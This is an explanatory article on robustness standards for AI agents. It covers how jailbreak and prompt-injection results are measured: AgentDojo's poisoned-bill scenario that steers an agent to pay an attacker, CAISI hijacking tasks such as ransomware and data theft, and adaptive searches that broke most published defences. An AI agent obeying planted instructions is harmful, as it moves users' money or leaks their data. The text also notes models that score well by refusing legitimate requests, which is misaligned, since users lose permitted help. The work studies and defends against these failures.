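# Robustness standards for AI agents: resistance to known attacks, certification and the risk from unknown attacks

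## AI agents, the attacks on them and what a robustness standard specifies

A robustness standard for AI agents specifies how well an agent must withstand deliberate attempts to steer it before it counts as robust. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, to take several steps towards a goal. Agents read material that strangers can write, including web pages, incoming emails and shared files, and they act on it by sending messages, moving money or running code. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it may therefore be able to direct those actions.

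### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. Software around the model, usually called the harness, turns the text into action by running a loop, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The harness prompts the model and processes the output, for instance by calling a function with the inputs the model has chosen. It then puts the result into the next prompt and repeats the process.

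After a few turns, the prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the model's earlier output and the tools' results. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers can put markers around the outside material, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says agents are vulnerable because trusted instructions and outside data are combined in this way.

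Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately so that it is never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to prioritise instructions or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the weakness, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language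 model.

This argument applies to the model, but software outside the model can still impose firm limits, for example by withholding the tool that sends money. David C recommends such limits over trying to filter out malicious text.

### Jailbreaks, direct and indirect prompt injection

The main types of attack differ in who the attacker is and what the attacker can access. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to bypass restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. In direct prompt injection, the user is also the attacker and types instructions that override those of the application's developer, for example to extract the developer's confidential instructions or misuse the agent's tools. The two types overlap, and NIST groups both under "direct prompting attacks".

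Indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker is a third party who may never interact with the agent, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text calling for the candidate's approval. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes an email from a stranger that leads an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

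Good results against jailbreaks are weak evidence of resistance to hijacking. A model can learn to refuse obviously harmful requests, but many hijacking attacks involve ordinary actions, such as making a payment or sending an email, that are harmful only because the user never asked for them. The remedies also differ, because a company can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but the author of a poisoned web page may have no account to close. An attacker can still use jailbreak techniques in hijacking by putting a jailbreak inside a poisoned document. Indirect injection is the attack most specific to agents. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy in November, and the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems.

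### A hijacking scenario in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test suite whose format much later work has adopted. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has its own tools and a stored state, such as account balances, files and past transactions.

One of the banking tasks is to pay a bill that the user has saved as a file. The testers pair this user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. Here, the goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The testers then insert the attack into material that the agent will need to read and that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the bill.

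The agent first calls the tool that opens the file. The harness then adds the file's contents, including the poisoned passage, to the next prompt. The agent must take the payee and the amount from the file and ignore a different request for money in the same file. A rule against acting on anything in the document would defeat the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill.

When the run ends, two short programs check the result. One checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly, and the other checks whether it made the attacker's transfer. The agent may have done both, one or neither. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed programs rather than a language model to judge the result because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging it.

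AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every injection task in that setting. In the banking setting, 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks give 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases across the four settings. By June 2026 the number had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but be useless.

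A low attack success rate can reflect incompetence as well as resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. AgentDojo therefore also includes runs in which the user requests the injection task, to test whether the agent can do it.

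A test of this kind can be static, with attacks fixed in advance, or adaptive, with an attacker who studies a particular agent or defence and changes the attack in response. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks because they consider it extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack but is not robust. They approximated an adaptive attacker by trying four prepared attacks on each case and counting a success if any worked, which raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points. This is a mild form of adaptation because the attacker writes nothing new for the target.

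AgentDojo is still in use. *StepGuard* (2026) tested a defence on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer suite with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them.

### The five parts of a standard

An attack success rate becomes a verdict only under a rule, and any such rule has to settle five things:

- The system tested: the model alone, or the whole product with its guardrails, harness and tools.
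- The threat model: what the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can spend.
- The definition of failure: which outcomes count against the agent.
- The pass rule: how often the testers try each attack, and how many failures they accept.
- The period of validity: how long a pass lasts, and which changes end it early.

Suppose a bank will accept an agent only if attacks succeed in no more than 25% of cases. This limit is arbitrary, but published results show that whether an agent passes also depends heavily on the rest of the standard. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. An attacker who correctly named both the user and the model succeeded in 47.7% of cases, so the agent would fail.

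With a tool filter added, the same model had an attack success rate of 7.5%, which is a comfortable pass. The filter makes the model choose the tools it will need before it reads any outside material, so an agent that has chosen only to read emails cannot later send one. The filter gives no protection when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the cases. In the bill payment example, the agent must have access to payments to do the user's task.

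It can be hard to state exactly which system was tested. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, treat an agent as a compound of models, memory and tools, and point out that the line between the agent and its environment is difficult to draw. They suggest that several nested boundaries may be necessary. A model's name can also be too imprecise to identify the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms, which have different safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test result that depends on those safeguards applies to only one form.

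Changing the threat model can also change whether an agent passes. When the attacker got the user's name wrong, the success rate against the GPT-4o agent without the filter fell to 23.2%, just within the bank's limit. Where the attack enters can matter far more. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, with identical attack text placed either in the data a tool returned or in the description that explains the tool to the model. The table gives the average success rates for two of the models.

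| Model | Attack in the tool's output | Attack in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A bank that tested only tool outputs would accept Gemini-3-Flash and reject GPT-4.1, and one that tested only tool descriptions would do the opposite. Most of the 13 models had no such hidden weakness, and testing tool outputs alone understated the worse of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But changing the entry point reversed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models.

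NIST's taxonomy provides terms for describing a threat model. It separates the attacker's goals (disrupting a service, corrupting its results, stealing information or enabling misuse) from the attacker's capabilities, such as sending queries to the model or altering the documents it will read. It also distinguishes attackers by how much they know about the model, from full knowledge of its internals to almost none.

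The definition of failure matters most when an attack partly succeeds. One AgentDojo injection task has the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often completed one part but never both, so its recorded attack success rate was 0%. Under this scoring, an agent could leak the user's data and still be counted as resisting the attack. A standard could also count disruption as failure. In the 2024 tests, most models' completion rates for user tasks fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack, whether or not the attacker achieved their goal. Severity also varies with the product. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection with limited impact on an agent with narrow permissions could cause data theft on one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

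The filtered GPT-4o agent, with its 7.5% attack success rate, would fail a rule that allows no successful attacks. It might also fail a rule that sets a separate limit for each setting, because an average can hide a high rate in one of them. Without the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads. The number of attempts also matters, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. The k-attempt success rate, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same goal succeeds, is the more relevant measure wherever an attacker can easily try again.

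NIST cautions that an evaluation result may not stay valid, because it measures vulnerability at one moment and attackers may then develop new methods or developers may improve the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed the bank's test when attacks succeeded 11% of the time, but failed it once CAISI and British colleagues had written attacks for that model, which succeeded 81% of the time. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, an approach that makes any pass provisional.

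### Two meanings of "certified"

The word "certified" has two unrelated uses in this field. One refers to a conformity certificate, a document in which an auditor states that a product met a standard's requirements at a given time. Current certification schemes issue these certificates. How much assurance a certificate provides depends on the five choices in the standard behind it, so an accurate certificate can provide little assurance if the standard is lenient.

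A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that no attack in a precisely defined set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has tried. It does not cover attacks outside the set. Engineers have long used proofs of this general kind in avionics and cryptography, but NIST observes that they are so expensive that they are mostly used where regulations require them. Researchers do not yet know whether the methods can handle today's large models at an acceptable cost.

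Some guarantees concern the software around the model rather than the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum cites CaMeL, a design in which a separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a fixed policy. Such a guarantee may not cover every attack. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing containing an injection that aims only to make the agent recommend that hotel. The agent calls no forbidden tool, so a design that only isolates tool calls would not prevent the attack. Guarantees are also separate from certification, since an agent can hold a conformity certificate without any guarantee, and a research prototype's guarantee may never have been audited.

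The central question is what a standard should require for an agent to count as robust. An agent passes a known-attack standard if it consistently resists the attacks in a catalogue. It fails a zero-failure standard if any attack within the stated threat model succeeds, and the strictest form of that standard also requires a robustness guarantee. Under either standard some risk remains, including from attacks that nobody has yet devised, and the methods available for bounding that risk limit how informative the standard can be.

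## Resistance to known attacks as a pass mark

The catalogue in a known-attack standard may list individual attacks or attack families, which are groups of attacks that work by the same mechanism, whatever their wording. Testers run the catalogue against the agent in a fixed set of scenarios, calculate the attack success rate and compare it with a preset limit. An agent can pass even if some attacks succeed, as long as the rate stays under the limit. The standard sets no requirements for attacks outside the catalogue.

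A usable pass mark also needs a minimum score for ordinary work, to catch agents that resist attacks only by refusing too much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, warns that some of the small GPT-6 Luna model's high scores against jailbreaks may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### The case for a fixed catalogue

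The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is one such catalogue. The security company Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. In July 2026 Anthropic used a version with 28 scenarios to test its Claude Opus 5 model. In each scenario an agent does a realistic task, such as writing code, calling tools or operating a computer through its graphical interface. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm by stealing private data, destroying data, compromising a system or spending money. Gray Swan collected them from a public competition, removed duplicates and kept 1,130 that transferred well from one model to another.

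Because the attacks stay the same, testers can repeat the test whenever the model or its safeguards change. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses have not returned. With a shared catalogue, testers can also compare companies, which they cannot do with a developer's private tests.

Testing against known attacks is also affordable, because much of the expense of security testing lies in finding attacks that work, and someone who reuses a catalogue of them can skip that step. Gray Swan, for example, improves its automated attacker, Shade, through search, reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and human insight. Gray Swan's test of Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, involved about 7,100 runs.

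Finally, a failed test gives developers something more specific to fix than an overall impression that the agent is somewhat vulnerable. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on browser tasks and recorded 29 successful attacks with its safeguards off. In Anthropic's products, an older model answers requests that trip a cybersecurity or biology filter. Anthropic traced 21 of the 29 successes to these older models, including 20 to Claude Opus 4.8.

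Repeatability depends on getting the settings right. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. In July, attacks on Opus 5 "without thinking" succeeded in 0.39% of attempts when the model was operating a computer. In September, with the correct setting, they succeeded in 3.57%. Other details of the test had also changed, but an error of this kind could easily turn a fail into a pass.

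Catalogues of known attacks also become less informative once models score near the maximum. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason. This matters less for a pass mark than for a ranking, because a minimum that every new model meets can still exclude weak products. But a high score may show only that a developer trained its model on very similar attacks. OpenAI partly guards against this in its fixed jailbreak test by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data.

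### Four readings of "consistent"

A standard that requires "consistent resistance" could mean any of the following:

- A low average: the success rate over the whole catalogue stays under the limit.
- A low rate in the worst family: every attack family has to stay under the limit separately.
- A low rate after k attempts: the limit applies to the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- A low rate on every surface: each environment in which the agent works, such as the browser, coding or computer use, has to stay under the limit separately.

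Suppose the limit on the attack success rate is 2%. On an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%, so the model passes on either measure. But the 15-attempt rate varied by surface. It was 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a computer through its graphical interface, so Fable 5.1 would fail if the limit applied to each surface separately.

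An average attack success rate can hide a family of attacks that always works. If a catalogue has 20 equally large families and an agent always falls for one but never for the others, its average attack success rate is 5%. An attacker who knows about that one family can use it every time. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same poisoned email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The number of victims then depends on how well that email works, and the average over the catalogue may be a poor guide to that.

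Anthropic and OpenAI mostly divide their published scores by surface, number of attempts or type of access, rather than by attack family. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test shows roughly how much a breakdown by category can matter, although it groups attacks by subject rather than mechanism. GPT-6 Astra resisted an average of 96.0% of attacks across five categories, but only 91.5% in cybersecurity, its worst category. If the standard allowed at most 5% of attacks to succeed, the model would pass on its average but fail on cybersecurity.

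### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of 1% per attempt becomes 14% after 15 attempts and 87% after 200.

The formula can be checked against published results. The Gray Swan figures in the table come from Anthropic's July tests. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

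| Model and test | Reported rate, one attempt | Number of attempts (k) | Formula's prediction | Reported rate after k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the rate in all four cases, and rounding does not explain the difference. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 at one attempt were 0.15%, the lowest figure that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

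The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If ten scenarios each have an attack success rate of 10%, an attacker who makes 15 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 79% of them. If attacks instead always work in one scenario and never in the other nine, the average rate is still 10%, but the attacker succeeds in only 10% of scenarios, however many attempts they make.

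The correct method is to apply the formula to each scenario's own rate and then average the results. By Jensen's inequality, this never gives a higher figure than applying the formula once to the average rate, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. The two figures are nearly equal when the success rate is low in every scenario. For example, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of roughly 7,100 runs, or 0.07%. From this the formula predicts a success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, which matches the reported rate.

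Anthropic's other July tests show the clustering directly. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking on and no added safeguards, and 0.54% succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. At that rate, the formula would predict at least one success in about 66% of the scenarios, but all the successes came from one scenario (7%). In the coding test, a rate of 0.56% would imply successes in about 67% of the scenarios, but only 13 of 40 (33%) had any.

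The result for Opus 4.6 probably has the same explanation. A rate of 78.6% matches 11 breached scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, while most of the others were quite easy to breach.

A standard should require testers to measure the k-attempt rate, because calculating it from a published average can give a figure that is much too high. The calculated figure can also be too low, because attackers who learn from their failures are more likely to succeed on later attempts. The standard should also require results for each scenario, since even a k-attempt rate that rises slowly can mean that the agent has a few serious weaknesses that an attacker can exploit almost at once.

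The right number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. Anthropic considers 200 attempts per scenario deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers do not know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection each time they try. This argument is good for attacks on one closely watched target but weaker for mass attacks, in which each victim may see only one attempt. If each attempt had a 0.07% chance of success, attacking a thousand agents once each would produce 0.7 successes on average, and attacking a million would produce 700.

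### Surfaces and safeguards

Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browser use separately. Shade attacks the coding and computer-use agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, and each of the 129 browser scenarios allows 10 attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's July results, with thinking on and no added safeguards.

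| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Models can be compared within a column, but comparisons along a row are much less reliable because the attacks and scenarios differ as well as the surface. Even so, a buyer who saw only the coding results would have had no warning of Mythos 5's weakness in the browser. Opus 4.6 had shown an even larger contrast, with no successful attacks in 200 attempts on a restricted coding task, according to VentureBeat, compared with the 78.6% for the graphical interface.

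When a system card contains many such figures, its author can choose which to emphasise. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers argue that Anthropic disclosed Mythos 5's weaker protection against prompt injection, but quietly and under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the pattern common among the leading developers. A standard that specifies the attack surfaces and the measure in advance would leave less room for selective emphasis.

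The safeguards around a model can affect its results even more than the surface it is tested on. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, and described the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. The zero applies only with auto mode, a set of safeguards that combines probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with thinking enabled and 15 with it disabled.

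Under a standard that allows no successful attacks, Opus 5 would pass as part of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in the test, with auto mode on, but would fail as a model alone. The pass matters to people who use Cowork that way, while the failure matters more to a company that builds its own agent on the model and may not have equivalent protection. Cowork always runs the probes, so the risk with auto mode off probably lies somewhere between the two, but Anthropic left this configuration out to compare the raw model with its safest setup.

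By September Anthropic had reduced the browser test to 110 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of them without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For the older Fable 5, the figures were 18 and 1. Anthropic explains that testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models. A zero result therefore shows resistance to known attacks, and a limited sample cannot establish that the true rate is zero.

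A safeguard against misuse of a powerful model can make an agent easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 did poorly in Anthropic's September coding test, where Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without the probes, because the cybersecurity filter had diverted 95% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

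Opus 5's coding score also worsened between July and September, from 0.56% to 2.68% of attempts. The September test was the first to include these diversions, which affected 57% of Opus 5's requests. Sonnet 5, which had no diversions, again scored 0.3%, and attacks succeeded in the same number of scenarios, so the diversions are the most likely cause of Opus 5's change. A certificate for "Opus 5" that did not mention them would cover two noticeably different systems.

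A standard needs a margin of error around its limit, because some differences in attack success rate are too small to support a verdict. In July, when Anthropic added probes to Opus 5 with thinking turned off, the measured success rate of attacks in computer use rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. The difference was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic attributes to noise. A limit of 0.4% would have passed the agent without the probes and failed it with them.

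### Comparing developers' scores

The Gray Swan benchmark is the best basis for comparing companies if the versions match. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, except the Fable 5 figure, which comes from The Decoder. The later figures come from the September system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI, each for its own models.

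| Model | July version, 1,130 attacks | Enlarged version, about 1,800 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

All three models scored on both versions of the catalogue did worse on the enlarged one. Some requests to Fable 5 were diverted to older models, but this does not seem to explain its worse score, because attacks succeeded slightly less often on those requests than on the ones it answered itself. The new scenarios and attacks were probably harder. With a limit of 3%, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the catalogue was used.

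The scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra can almost be compared directly. Gray Swan tested both in 2026 with attacks from the same two rounds of competition, 1,804 for Fable 5.1 and 1,810 for Astra. The main difference is that OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Fable 5.1 had its general misuse filters but no protection specific to prompt injection. This should favour Astra, so Fable 5.1's lead is probably real, although the exact ratio between the scores is uncertain.

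Other comparisons on the same benchmark are less fair. Anthropic warns that models that were targets in the competition tend to do worse, because contestants tailored their attacks to them. In July it said that the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable for this reason, and in September it stopped reporting scores for models that had been targets. The September comparison did not include Astra. The strongest model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

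Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after publishing Fable 5.1's results (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model would need its own test even if Fable 5.1 had passed.

OpenAI also publishes results from its own tests, which use an automated attacker called GPT-Red and score direct and indirect prompt injection separately. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones. A standard that combined the two scores could make an agent look much safer from hijacking than it is.

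TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. They are also not comparable with Gray Swan's scores. Astra's 0.21% and Fable 5.1's 0.1% are both single-attempt rates, but the attacks, scenarios and safeguards were different.

The two tests also give different estimates of how much OpenAI's models have improved. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of indirect attacks fell to about one-eighteenth on OpenAI's own test, but only to about one-third on Gray Swan's. Part of the difference may arise because Gray Swan's figure allows 15 attempts, and repeated attempts can make large improvements look smaller. But OpenAI also trains its models to resist an automated attacker like GPT-Red, so Astra had been trained against attacks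 similar to those in OpenAI's test. A pass mark is therefore stronger evidence when it is based on a catalogue of attacks that the developer neither wrote nor trained on.

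## What happens when attackers adapt to an agent that passed

Testers fix a catalogue of attacks before the test, whereas an attacker can wait to see which agent they face and how it responds. The main objection to the known-attack standard builds on this difference:

- A pass shows that the agent resists the attacks in the catalogue.
- Real attackers choose or change their attacks after seeing how the agent and its defences respond.
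- Resistance to the catalogue does not carry over to attacks chosen in this way.
- A pass therefore predicts little about what a real attacker will achieve.

The opening statement is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on two empirical questions: whether resistance to a catalogue of known attacks carries over to new ones, and whether real attackers bother to adapt. Most of the evidence concerns the first. The clearest comes from researchers who compared known attacks with attacks designed for the specific system being tested.

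### The same systems under known and new attacks

CAISI published such a comparison in January 2025. Its agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that newer models have since replaced. CAISI chose it because it was among the models most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo.

Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, then tested them on other user tasks from that setting. The strongest new attack produced the 81% success rate, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks. Testing on different tasks makes the result more realistic, because someone who plants text in an email rarely knows what the user will ask the agent to do. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, although they were written for the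 office setting.

CAISI found that AgentDojo left out some attackers' goals as well as some of their methods. It had no tasks in which the attacker tried to make the agent run a program on the user's computer, steal the user's files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day. When CAISI added such tasks, the agent frequently carried them out.

CAISI also tested five injection tasks that ranged widely in severity. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded in 57% of cases with one try and in 80% with 25 tries. Success varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious script was highly damaging and often succeeded, while the file theft succeeded much less often.

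A result from one model and one set of attacks could be an unlucky case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked the method they thought most likely to break each defence. Their automated methods all repeatedly propose attacks, score how close each comes to working, and use the best to produce the next batch. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

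| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
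| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76% to 95% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, is the closest parallel to an agent that has passed a known-attack test. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time, but a search-based attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Attack success rates also rose from as little as 1% to above 95% against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside material. For these systems, a low success rate for known attacks was almost no evidence of resistance to new ones.

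The study does not show how hard the defences were to break. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the defences were single measures that researchers had added to models from 2025 or earlier, and a late-2026 product may combine several measures with a more resistant model.

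### Fixed disguises and adaptive search in 2026

In tests, newer models lose much less robustness when attackers adapt, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with jailbreaks based on 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model, modified not to refuse, wrote the adaptive attacks. Because the study tested jailbreaks rather than hijacking, its results apply to hijacking only by analogy.

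The simplest method applied six fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or framing it as role-play. A persuasion method rewrote each request once, without using any reply. Iterative refinement revised a prompt after each refusal, and tree search developed several versions at once and dropped the weak ones, for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
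|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

If the limit on successful attacks were 2%, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would both pass a test that used the fixed disguises and fail one that used tree search. Tree search succeeds more often partly because it can try several prompts for each request. But even counted together, the six disguises had only 80 successes against Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 1.0% of the requests, while tree search worked on 8.5%.

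Learning from the target's replies explains only some of this advantage. Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of tree search's successes came in the first round, when the attacking model had received little or no feedback. Against Fable 5.1, the single persuasive rewrite did almost as well as the full search. An attacker may therefore be able to beat a catalogue just by writing a plausible new framing for each request, which takes less effort than studying the target.

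The exact rates depend on how successes are judged. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The original June version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported higher success rates for tree search, 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. One of those three judges approved almost every success the attack software flagged, so the panel rejected fewer of them.

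Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search also comes mainly from answering less often. Across tree search and persuasion, Fable 5 replied to 56% of the prompts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. When Franco counted only the prompts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. The gap under persuasion was still clear, with success rates of 0.7% against Fable 5 and 3.1% against Opus 4.8.

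Across the two methods that Franco used against all three models, 8.2% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, the newest, compared with 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a new version will resist attacks as well as the old one. On Gray Swan's hijacking benchmark, though, Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5.

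### How much an attacker needs to know

Attackers need less inside knowledge to adapt than the objection suggests. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action. Nasr and colleagues broke it 76% of the time with a trial-and-error search, without any information about how it worked. With full knowledge of the design, they succeeded 95% of the time.

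A public competition in March and April 2025 gives similar evidence on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, all now old, about 1.8 million times. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw the results immediately and could revise their attacks. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had specified, across 44 scenarios.

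Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, where indirect injections succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. These results show that determined people could break any agent of that period. However, the contestants were competing for $171,800 in prizes and made an average of more than 80,000 attempts per model, which is more than most real targets would face.

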